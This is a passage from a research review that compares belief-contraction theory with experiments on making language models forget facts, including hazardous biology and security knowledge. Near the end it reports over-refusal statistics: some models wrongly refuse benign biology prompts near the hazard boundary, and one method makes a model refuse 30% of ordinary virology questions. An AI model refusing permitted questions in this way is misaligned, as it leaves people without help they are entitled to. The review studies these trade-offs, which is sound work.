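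Inference makes this worse. Suppose one paper states a dangerous result *r*, a second states *p* and a third states *q*. A developer who retrains without the first paper meets the data standard exactly, but the model can still learn *p* and *q* from the other two and derive *r*. The developer could also delete the second or third paper, but must then choose between giving up *p* and giving up *q*, as in contraction. Papers are also a coarser unit than beliefs, so deleting the one that states *p* removes everything else the model learned only from it, however harmless.

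## Experiments on facts that follow from other facts

In most unlearning experiments, researchers ask a model for the target fact and count it as forgotten if the model can't supply it. A few researchers also check whether the target still follows from other facts the model retains, which is the closest anyone has come to testing contraction in a language model. If unlearning removes only the target, they call it superficial rather than deep.

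### Deep unlearning defined by closure

Wu and colleagues start from the facts a model knows and a list of rules for combining them. We can call the list of facts *B*, because it works like a belief base, and the list of rules *R*. The deductive closure Ω(*B*, *R*) is the smallest set that contains *B* and to which the rules add nothing new. If a method removes the facts *U*, it has deeply unlearned the target *k* when

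*k* ∉ Ω(*B* ∖ *U*, *R*)

This is the AGM success postulate for a belief base, with Ω in place of Cn.

In one example, the target is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model has also learned that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and one rule is that a husband's child is also his wife's child. If the model loses only the target, anyone who extracts the other two facts can deduce it. To unlearn the target deeply, the model must also lose at least one of those two facts.

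Camila's case has two minimal deep unlearning sets. Both contain the target. One also contains the fact about Wyatt's father, and the other also contains the fact about Camila's husband. The definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

These sets are minimal cuts through Hansson's kernels, with the restriction that rules can't be removed. Here the target is a kernel by itself, and the facts about father and husband form another. The target still follows exactly when the remaining facts include a whole kernel. So *U* achieves deep unlearning exactly when it contains at least one fact from every kernel, and it is minimal when no fact can be dropped from it without leaving some kernel whole.

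Protecting the rules makes sense only if they are true. The rule in the example fails if Wyatt is Xavier's son by an earlier marriage. Of the ten rules that Wu and colleagues list for deriving that someone is a child, two would also count a son's wife or a daughter's husband as a child. This may be a misprint, but a false rule creates a false kernel, and a developer who trusted it would remove facts that never supported the target.

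### Searching for minimal sets

To score a method, Wu and colleagues need to know which minimal set it came closest to removing. This problem is NP-hard in general, so they use a randomised search to generate many minimal sets:

1. Put the target on a removal list.
2. Find every way the rules can derive it. For each derivation that the list doesn't already break, add one of its premises, chosen at random.
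3. Treat each added premise in the same way, since the rules might otherwise derive it again from other facts.
4. When every derivation is broken, go through the list and put back any fact that can return without making the target derivable.
5. Start again with new random choices.

After step 3, the rules can't restore any listed fact, because every derivation of one lacks a premise. Step 4 then makes the set minimal. The search may miss some sets, but that can only understate a method's recall.

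For more than half of the facts in the dataset, the search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. Anna had three ways to forget where the key was, or five when she had a second way to infer it. Even with a small invented community, a developer asked to make a model forget one fact must often choose among many sets of facts to remove.

### One fact at a time

The dataset describes 100 fictitious people over four generations. It has 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deriving family relationships. Wu and colleagues invented it because real databases had too many gaps. For example, one might record that country A borders country B but not that B borders A.

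They trained four models until each had memorised the facts, then chose 55 target facts, five for each of 11 relationships, and unlearned them one at a time. They used four methods: gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and "Who's Harry Potter". The last two begin by overtraining a copy of the model on the target. The task-vector method then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights, while "Who's Harry Potter" lowers the probability of whatever the overtrained copy had become more likely to write.

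The table gives the results from the 2024 version of the study (a revision followed in 2025). Each figure is the average share of other facts that the model retained once recall had reached 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
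| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 gave the best result, but the model lost 23% of the other facts, about 160 of them, in forgetting one. Even this counts as deep unlearning only if recall reaches 1. The damage was worst among facts near the target. With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones.

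Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss of accuracy. The methods were trained only on the target, with no information about which supporting facts to remove. Their recall rose because the damage spread to neighbouring facts, some of which happened to belong to a minimal set. The experiment therefore shows that accidental damage is a poor substitute for choosing premises deliberately, but not that deep unlearning must cause a large loss of accuracy.

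The models are also old, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and the newest, Llama 3, from 2024. Except for "Who's Harry Potter", the unlearning methods generally did better on the Llama models than on the two smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts are connected, so a current model might lose less. The models' age matters less for inference, because a program applies the rules, so a model doesn't score better for being too weak to draw the conclusion itself.

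### Support that falls short of proof

Family relationships suit this approach because a few exact rules cover most of them. Outside such domains, one fact often supports another without entailing it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* therefore uses a judge instead of rules, and its list of facts also records the model's confidence in each one.

The test used 200 target facts for each of two models, taken from YAGO3-10, a database of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. For each target, the researchers looked for chains of up to three facts connecting its subject to its object. They asked the model whether each candidate fact was true, offering "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as answers, and corrected the probabilities for over- or underconfidence. They kept a fact as evidence if the model chose "Yes" and the entropy of its answer, a measure of its uncertainty, was at most 1 bit. This threshold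 is generous because it can admit a fact to which the model gives a probability of only 50%.

A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how well the evidence supported the target, under instructions to use no outside knowledge. The forgetting score is the average proportional fall in this rating. A drop from 4 to 3, for example, is a proportional fall of 0.25.

One target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the entropy of the model's answer rose from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, so the fact would count as forgotten in a direct test. But the model still contained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two facts. The inference is a good guess but isn't valid, because architects can work for a company without designing all of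 its buildings.

Adding sentences to a set never removes one of its logical consequences, but new information can ruin a good guess, as learning that another firm designed Brookfield Place would ruin this one. Forgetting a fact that counted against the target can also make the target easier to infer. The argument that a cut through every kernel is enough assumes that removing facts never creates new support, so it doesn't apply to evidence of this kind. A developer would have to reassess the remaining facts after each removal.

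The table compares the forgetting score for the target alone with the score when the judge also saw the supporting facts. "Local retention" is the share of unchanged answers about 2,000 neighbouring facts. The targets appeared in training as either sentences or questions. Gradient ascent changed all the weights here, while NPO used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Model and method | Training format | Target alone | With supporting facts | Local retention |
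|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | Questions | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | Sentences | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | Questions | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NPO | Questions | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

The supporting facts lowered the score in all 40 combinations of model, method and format. The reduction was at least 20% in most combinations and above 30% in more than half. High scores usually came with heavy local damage, as with gradient ascent in the first row. NPO with the question format on Llama was an encouraging exception, but the same procedure achieved almost nothing on Qwen.

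In the results for questions, some of the apparent forgetting may be a general shift away from answering "Yes". Training on a question whose right answer is "Yes" makes the model less likely to say "Yes", and the test questions have the same three options. This shift would also explain some of the damage to neighbouring facts.

Unlearning looked more successful when the researchers raised the confidence threshold for including a fact in the evidence. The judge had therefore been using facts that the model held only weakly. A specification that counted only confident beliefs would miss the support that these facts provide.

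Three doctoral students rated the evidence for 50 of the targets, and their ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. Some disagreements arose because the judge missed an inference that took several steps. Others arose because the students overlooked routes through 50 to 100 facts, so human ratings would not have been an error-free standard either.

### Choosing the premises before training

Both of these studies score a model after unlearning. DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), a method published in September 2026, selects supporting facts before unlearning and adds them to the forget set. A developer can then apply any existing unlearning method to the enlarged set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* describes three stages, which we can illustrate with the target fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings.

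The first stage searches for paths from Ron to Ginny. The program prompts the model for facts about Ron and lists every person or thing in the answer as a candidate. It adds more candidates using the Jacobian lens, a tool that decodes words from the model's intermediate layers, because the internal states may represent someone the answer leaves out. The program then prompts the model to state whether and how each candidate is related to Ron. Each relation in its answers extends a path, and the search continues from the new person until it reaches Ginny or the maximum path length. At the last permitted step, the program checks only for links to Ginny, which saves a lot of time.

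The second stage prunes these paths. A separate language model reads the facts on each path and rejects the path if they don't jointly support the target. For example, Ron and Ginny may both be connected to Hagrid, but that doesn't make them siblings. The program then uses the multiple-choice check described under vacuity to discard facts that the model being tested hasn't learned.

In the third stage, the surviving facts form a network, and removing a fact costs as much as the model's confidence in it. The program finds the cheapest set *C* that breaks every path from Ron to Ginny:

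minimise the sum of *u*(*t*) over the facts *t* in *C*, where *u*(*t*) is the model's confidence in *t*

This is a minimum cut. Anna's beliefs about the key happen to form a suitable network. Two links lead from the key to the blue box (*p*, that the key is inside the box, and *s*, that the key is always in the same room as the box), and one leads from the box to the cellar (*q*, that the box is in the cellar). Suppose her confidence is 0.6 in *p*, 0.7 in *s* and 0.9 in *q*. Cutting the first two links would remove beliefs with a total confidence of 1.3, while cutting the third would remove only 0.9, so DUMIC would remove *q*.

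Computers can find minimum cuts quickly even in large networks, but choosing the best cut through an arbitrary collection of kernels is hard. DUMIC gains this speed by assuming that support is always a path between two things. It may also remove too much, because facts from two accepted paths can form a third path, and the cut has to break that path too, even if that path doesn't support the target.

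The Jacobian lens raised the share of targets with at least one accepted path from 76% to 93% on Google's Gemma4-31B and from 91% to 96% on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The search still missed many paths. It found 1,376 accepted paths on Gemma and 2,618 on Qwen, while a reference network built from the text of the novels yielded 2,794 and 3,197, respectively.

### Results on two current models

To build that reference network, the researchers used GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books. For each model, they chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. They used three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus the minimum cuts, and the targets plus every supporting fact the search had found. The minimum cuts added 136 facts for Qwen and 132 for Gemma, while including all the supporting facts added 516 and 539.

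This study calculates its forgetting score differently from the score of the same name in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* A supporting path from the reference network scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on the path wrong or answers "Unknown". Otherwise, the path's score is the proportional fall in the confidence of its weakest fact. The program averages the scores over the paths for each target, then over the targets. Local retention is the share of answers that stayed the same for nearby facts that don't support the target. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain loss, together with accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test on which Qwen originally scored 0.900 and Gemma 0.814.

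| Model | Forget set | Forgetting | Local retention | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and all support | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target and all support | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |

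On Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the forgetting that removing all the support did, with far less damage. On Gemma, the compromise was less attractive, since the forgetting score reached only 0.583. Removing all the support scored 0.999, but that is hardly a better result, because the model also changed its answers to four in five questions about nearby facts. A model that gets most questions about Hogwarts wrong will break almost every path by accident. In the most extreme cases on Gemma, training on all the support with gradient ascent or plain NPO gave a perfect forgetting score of 1.000, but 0.000 for both local retention and reasoning.

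Neither measure captures collateral loss in the AGM sense. Local retention excludes the supporting facts, so it doesn't fall when a model loses all of them, even if the model could have kept roughly 400. The forgetting score doesn't penalise those losses either. The comparison in the table therefore understates the advantage of the cut. The forgetting score also excludes the target, so in principle a model could score 1 and still state outright that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

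Some of DUMIC's improvement came from the extra training examples. Enlarging the target-only set for Qwen to the same size, 236 examples, raised its forgetting score with this version of NPO from 0.555 to 0.716. Choosing the right facts accounted for the remaining rise to 0.883, about half of the total. With gradient ascent, choosing the facts raised forgetting only from 0.871 to 0.926, while local retention fell from 0.857 to 0.745, so a developer might reasonably decide against it.

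The outcome also depended on how the researchers updated the weights. When they used LoRA on Qwen, training on the targets alone gave three of the five methods negative forgetting scores, meaning that the model had, on balance, become more confident of the supporting facts. The worst score, −0.643 for gradient ascent with a retain loss, rose to 0.548 when the forget set included the cut.

Forgetting got worse as the list of targets grew. DUMIC's average score over five methods on Qwen was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The score for one method, a simplified version of NPO, fell from 0.996 to 0.485. The researchers suggest that the search covered the additional targets less well. Those targets also had fewer supporting paths, because the facts with the most paths were ranked first, so each missed path counted for more in the average. A dangerous field of biology contains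 far more than 200 facts.

### Confidence and entrenchment

Like Gärdenfors's entrenchment ordering, DUMIC's weights determine which premise the agent gives up. The two also have similar rules. DUMIC treats a path as only as strong as its weakest fact, and Gärdenfors treats a conjunction as exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. In probability theory, small doubts about separate facts can add up, so a path can be less probable than its weakest fact but never more probable. The weakest-fact rule therefore gives the highest confidence in the whole path that probability theory allows, which is a cautious choice for judging whether a secret is safe.

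Unlike an ordering, numerical weights can be added up. If Anna always gave up the least entrenched belief in each kernel, then with the confidences above she would give up *p* from one kernel and *s* from the other, and keep *q*, her strongest belief. DUMIC removes *q* instead, because its weight is less than the combined weight of *p* and *s*. A developer who wants to keep total losses small needs this comparison, which an ordering can't express.

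In practice, the weights may have little effect. A fact reaches the third stage only if the model answers its question correctly with enough confidence. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* lists thresholds of up to 1 bit of entropy, and even at that limit the right answer must have a probability of at least 50%. Any two facts therefore have a combined weight of at least 1, while no single fact has a weight above 1. Giving up two facts to save one would never reduce the total weight lost, however valuable that one was. Confidence would mainly affect the choice between cuts with the same number of facts.

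The more serious objection is that a model's confidence in a fact doesn't measure how useful the fact is. Anna needs *q* to find the spare fuses, but DUMIC's weights don't reflect this. A model may assign almost full confidence to a piece of trivia and much less to something a doctor needs to know. Gärdenfors wanted people to keep the beliefs with the most explanatory power, which may not be the ones they are surest of.

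The weights might happen to help with hazardous knowledge. A model is probably less confident of facts that few documents mention, so the cut would tend to keep famous facts and remove obscure ones, which users would find harder to supply themselves. But the cut would also be more likely to remove the hard-to-find innovations with broad applications that worried Lewis and colleagues, because they too would have low weights.

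A developer can replace the weights without changing the algorithm. A fact's weight could be an expert's estimate of its usefulness, reduced according to how much it would help someone cause harm. A fact that must stay could have infinite weight. If one of the supporting paths consists entirely of such facts, every cut has infinite weight, and the program reports that the request is impossible. This would implement the earlier check on whether the protected beliefs imply the target, at least for the paths the search has found.

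### Six patterns of inference

Chains of facts are only one way to reach a conclusion. In August 2026, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, published a benchmark with six patterns of inference, built from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. They tested three models and six unlearning methods. Their measure of forget quality is

1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

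A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 20% scores 75%, and one that becomes more accurate gets a negative score. The table gives the scores for NPO and RMU on the smallest and largest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B.

| Pattern | What the model has to do | NPO, Llama | NPO, Qwen | RMU, Llama | RMU, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | State the fact | 71.9% | 58.9% | 22.0% | 50.7% |
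| Hypothetical syllogism | Follow a chain from A to B to C | 60.6% | 65.9% | 33.0% | 49.4% |
| Modus ponens | Apply a general rule to a case | 63.0% | 55.0% | 6.8% | 45.6% |
| Leibniz's law | Use another name for the same thing | 59.9% | 50.0% | 81.6% | 41.8% |
| Conjunctive composition | Find what meets two conditions | 44.3% | 66.1% | 87.9% | 35.4% |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Rule out the alternatives | 31.4% | 15.9% | 81.3% | 29.5% |
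| Modus tollens | Reason back from a false consequence | 26.8% | 41.8% | 10.6% | 33.6% |

A good score on direct questions or chains is a poor predictor of scores on the other patterns. NPO was consistently weak against elimination. On the third model, Qwen3-14B, it scored 4.7% on elimination, so the model kept about 95% of its original accuracy. RMU on Llama had the opposite profile, scoring high on elimination and low on modus ponens and modus tollens. A method called Attention-Shifting even made Llama more accurate on modus ponens questions, with a score of −54.8%. No pattern was hardest for every method, so an evaluator can't pick one as a worst case.

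Qian and colleagues test inference in the opposite direction from the deep unlearning studies. Their questions use the target fact as a step towards another answer, whereas DUMIC looks for facts that lead to the target. In one example, the target is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question is on which continent he held citizenship. If the model still answers "Europe", it may be relying on the fact it was supposed to forget.

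But a correct answer doesn't prove this. An AGM agent who gives up the belief that Louis Joseph was French may keep the weaker belief that he was European, and should if she wants to lose as little as possible. A low score on chains can therefore result from well-targeted forgetting as well as from failed forgetting. To tell the two apart, an evaluator could add questions whose answers depend specifically on France.

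Two of the methods for choosing what to remove also can't handle some of these patterns. The rules that Wu and colleagues use have no "not" or "or", so they can't express elimination or modus tollens. DUMIC considers only paths. The AGM theory doesn't have this limitation, because a kernel may contain sentences of any form. If Anna knows that the key is in one of three boxes and that two of them are empty, those beliefs together form a kernel for the belief that it is in the third. The facts about the two empty boxes don't give DUMIC a path from the key to the third box.

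## Experiments on hazardous and dual-use knowledge

A few dozen rules cover the relationships in a family tree, but nobody has a list of the rules for working out how to make a weapon from facts about viruses. Researchers therefore can't identify the kernels of hazardous knowledge, which are the minimal sets of facts that imply it. Instead, they train the model on examples and hope that it also forgets related hazardous knowledge without losing harmless knowledge.

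### WMDP and the cost of RMU

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public test of truly hazardous knowledge would help attackers, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. General science should stay in the model, while the most dangerous knowledge should be removed but is too sensitive to put in a test. The benchmark's questions cover the middle level, which is expert knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous kind. The published version has 3,668 four-option questions, which cost over $200,000 to write.

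Li and colleagues planned to remove the top level of knowledge by removing the middle level. For components, this is ordinary contraction by a conjunction. They mostly picked components with offensive uses, which amounts to a rule for choosing which conjunct to give up. Neighbours have no such role in the logic, because Anna can forget everything near a belief and still hold it, unless she derived it from what she forgot.

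In the experiment, forgetting spread to the top level. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning with RMU, a method that pushes a model's internal states on hazardous text towards a random direction. The biology forget set contained the papers behind the questions but not the questions, and the retain set was general text from Wikipedia.

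The table gives the percentage of questions that two larger models answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%. The last five rows come from MMLU, the broad exam.

| Test | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after | Mixtral before | Mixtral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 75.3 | 30.7 | 74.8 | 34.0 |
| WMDP computer security | 49.7 | 29.0 | 52.0 | 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 72.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 67.1 |
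| College biology | 88.9 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| Virology | 57.2 | 22.3 | 50.0 | 34.3 |
| College computer science | 63.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Computer security | 84.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |

This was a remarkable result for 2024, and three earlier methods did much worse on the smaller model. But Yi-34B lost all its measurable knowledge of introductory virology. Its overall MMLU score hardly moved because it averages 57 subjects. Li and colleagues say that RMU "unlearns too much", and that it can't determine exactly what to keep when Wikipedia is the retain set. The forgetting probably spread from the papers to whatever the model handles similarly, including both the held-back questions and introductory virology. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the added safety would justify the loss of general ability.

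### What later tests added

Newer methods have improved the scores without changing the specification. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, from November 2026, reports lower accuracy than RMU on WMDP's biology and computer security questions and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU. It still uses WMDP's collection of documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

Unlearning can still cause large losses that average scores don't show. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, one method made a small Llama model forget the Challenger disaster and lowered its MMLU score by less than one point, but the model's accuracy on one group of retain questions fell from 44% to 8%.

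Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, confirm on WMDP's biology questions that knowledge removed by current methods can often be recovered. They also found that several methods which hold the model close to its original state hardly reduced its hazardous knowledge at their usual settings. When they applied these methods more strongly to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, biology accuracy fell to between 23% and 25%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to between 20% and 30%, so the model was doing little better than guessing on both tests. Their own method, which changes only the parts of the network that appear to produce the hazardous answers, kept MMLU accuracy within three points of its original level.

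In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) object to testing forgetting and retention on unrelated questions. They built 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 dual-use concepts, such as encryption and social engineering. Each pair has one harmful and one benign use of the same concept. They trained models on all the examples, applied four unlearning methods to the harmful ones, and had a language model rate the answers. Their separation score is the average helpfulness of answers to benign queries minus the average harmfulness of answers to harmful ones.

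RMU had the best separation score of the four methods on Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.31. A model trained only on the benign half scored 0.62, so much better separation was possible. This comparison overstates the prospects for unlearning real hazards, though, because Kale and Harris had themselves taught the model the harmful answers, in separate examples that they could leave out. A model that learned virology from a textbook may have learned the hazardous and benign parts from the same page. The benchmark also excludes catastrophic topics such as bioterrorism. And because GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the benign ones, a model might separate them partly by style.

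Contraction also can't produce a high separation score where a harmful and a benign answer draw on the same fact. Suppose the owner of the house and a burglar both ask Anna where the key is. If she simply reports her beliefs, both get the same answer, whether or not her belief set contains the key's location. To help only the owner, she needs a policy about what to say, based on who is asking and why. High separation in such cases is therefore evidence of a good policy and not of forgetting.

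### How experts draw the line

All of these studies depend on someone deciding which knowledge is hazardous. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 specialists with doctorates did this for biology. They defined three sets, divided each into themes and the themes into categories, and wrote 542 prompts by hand. Every prompt went through three rounds of review and required consensus.

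- Catastrophe avoidance (249 prompts) covers a very small amount of knowledge about the worst outcomes, which models should refuse to give to general users.
- Biomedical dual-use research of concern (149 prompts) covers methods that scientists need but that others could misuse.
- Related biology (144 prompts) covers everything that models should always answer.

Ten of the 24 themes in the last set were deliberately chosen to be close to the boundary. These ten include virology, biosafety and bioweapons, but their prompts ask only for benign, general or widely known information. Marshall and colleagues describe the present boundary as a gradient rather than a solid line.

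When the gradient runs from general to detailed knowledge, logic handles it rather well. A detailed method *m* implies the general claim *c* that the thing can be done, but *c* does not imply *m*, so an agent can give up *m* and keep *c*. She must also give up *c* → *m*, the conditional that made recovery dangerous. With many levels of detail, the beliefs form a chain in which each implies the next weaker one, and specialists only have to decide where to cut it. The logic does not help them decide, and it does not account for danger that arises from combining several harmless details.

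Marshall and colleagues tested the prompts on 52 models. The share of hazardous prompts that a model refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, and only 10 of the 398 were usually refused by every model. The models therefore differed far more over what to refuse than the specialists' consensus might suggest. Most models answered over 98% of the related biology prompts. The strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 76.3%, and its mistaken refusals clustered in the themes close to the boundary, the same area where RMU damaged knowledge.

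These figures measure behaviour. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points, and its developer's external filter, which had produced none of the refusals in the first test, produced nearly all of them in the second. The grading also ignores whether an answer is correct, so a model that had forgotten a method and invented another could score as badly as one that remembered it.

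### Marking hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that erasing hazardous knowledge is the wrong aim. They say that a model must recognise a hazardous question to refuse it, and that it recognises such questions better if it knows the answers. In their method, Token Inoculation, they first train a model further on biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then train it to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company that runs the model never supplies the marker to ordinary users.

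A program labels sentences as hazardous by comparing each one with two groups of sentences, one containing keywords about manipulating organisms and the other clinical keywords. Sentences that resemble the first group more get higher scores. In the main experiment, the program labeled 40.5% of the sentences as hazardous. Lee and colleagues call this method a heuristic, and it is much cruder than the specialists' procedure in BioTIER.

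On multiple-choice questions, Token Inoculation cut Qwen2.5-14B's WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the model's average on biology, virology and non-science subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. RMU gave similar results, 22.9% and 72.7%. The two methods' results differ greatly when the model has to write its own answers, and the table shows the percentages for these questions. "Usable detail" means that at least one of three language-model judges found something in the answer that a person could act on.

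| Version of the model | Hazardous: right | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: wrong | Hazardous: usable detail | Virology: right | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training only | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
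| NPO | 2.5 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

The RMU model answered 91.2% of the hazardous questions wrongly and almost never refused. This is the inclusion problem on a large scale. The original model was already wrong more than half the time, so RMU didn't cause all these errors. A wrong answer can still be unsafe, because it can include correct details.

The comparison favours Token Inoculation in one respect. Lee and colleagues retrained their own model and the refusal-only model on questions without answer options, but they tested the RMU and NPO models as they were, with no training to refuse hazardous questions. A developer could presumably apply unlearning first and then train the model to refuse, but the study didn't test that combination.

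Lee and colleagues also tested the argument that knowledge makes refusal more precise. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked training examples from 30% to 100% and kept everything else fixed. Over 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge confined their refusals more closely to hazardous questions, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54. This also makes sense for Anna, because if she has forgotten which facts lead to the key, she can't tell which of a visitor's questions are steps towards it.

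Token Inoculation fails the AGM standard because the target never leaves the belief set. It does provide the kind of policy that Kale and Harris's test rewards, but the model also refuses 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. The protection covers only models that a company runs on its own computers. Lee and colleagues exclude anyone who holds the model's weights from their threat model.

### Protecting benign knowledge as a set of directions

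*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, keeps the aim of erasing but gives benign knowledge a stricter form of protection. Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, *h*, and multiplies it by a table of weights, *W*. The method runs benign queries through the model, records *h* at each word, and finds a small set of directions that accounts for 95% of the activity. It then changes the weights only in ways that have no effect along those directions. If the columns of *V* are the benign directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the new weights are

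*W* + Δ*W* × (*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

where Δ*W* is the change that unlearning would otherwise make and *I* leaves a list unchanged. For any *h* made up entirely of benign directions, the bracket gives zero, so the layer's output stays exactly as it was.

Suppose *h* has two numbers and benign queries use only the first. A benign query might give (5, 0) and a hazardous one (3, 4). The bracket turns these into (0, 0) and (0, 4), so unlearning can act on the hazardous query's second number without affecting the benign query. But if a hazardous query also gives (5, 0), the method can't affect it either. This is a geometric analogue of the proof that no contraction can remove a target that the protected beliefs imply.

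The benign directions took up an average of only 8% of the dimensions in the edited layers, which seemed to leave plenty of room for unlearning. The benign queries came from ConceptGuard, and the forget set came from 800 of WMDP's passages on computer security. The table gives percentages before and after unlearning for the version that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | Hazardous queries answered | WMDP computer security | MMLU | Benign queries answered |
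|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 100 → 100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 100 → 100 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 99.6 → 99.8 |

The benign scores are nearly perfect, but they measure only how often the model agreed to answer. Granite lost 20 points on MMLU while its benign score rose slightly, so a benign score for unlearning should count correct answers instead.

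The method barely reduced hazardous knowledge in the three models that kept their general ability, and acted mainly as a form of refusal training. After unlearning, Qwen answered far fewer hazardous queries but still recognised nearly as many right answers in the multiple-choice test. According to the study, Qwen already refused most such queries, and making hazardous text less likely made it refuse more. SmolLM almost never refused, and the method didn't change that.

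Granite lost hazardous knowledge, but it also lost much of its other knowledge. Protecting 99% of the benign activity instead of 95% raised its MMLU score to 43.3%, but also raised its hazardous-knowledge score from 28.1% to 33.3%. MMLU fell in every configuration with a large fall in hazardous accuracy. The study doesn't compare the method with RMU or NPO, so it's unclear whether its protection was better than theirs.

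### Do shared representations correspond to shared atoms?

The usual explanation for collateral loss is that the network uses some of the same internal structure, or representations, for both hazardous and benign knowledge. This sounds like Parikh's condition, which protects the parts of a belief set that share no atoms with the target. If shared representations corresponded to shared atoms, a developer could measure the shared representations and apply theorems about shared atoms.

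Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, ran the most useful experiment on this question. They varied the model and kept the data and the unlearning method fixed, whereas earlier researchers had compared different data or different methods. They trained six small models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia articles and chose biology as the subject to forget.

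Each layer had a small group of parameters reserved for biology: one attention head out of 32, and 64 other units out of 4,096. Under the special training procedure, biology articles changed only the reserved parameters. These parameters were switched off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network would learn to work without them. One model had ordinary training throughout, and the others used the special procedure for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their training, or for all of it. By three different measures, a larger share of special training made the model's internal states for biology and non-biology text more distinct.

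Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the most disentangled models suffered about a quarter as much damage as the ordinary one. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the damage was about 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which none of the methods was set up to protect, suffered more than distant subjects. Disentangling also reduced the damage to these three subjects with the other two methods, but the results for RMU were unclear.

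Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. Most obviously, it may have changed where the knowledge is stored. The procedure was designed to gather a subject into a few parameters, and knowledge in one place might be easier to remove for that reason alone. The models also started with different losses, so they measured each model against its own starting point. It is not yet known whether the effect is as large in a model a thousand times bigger.

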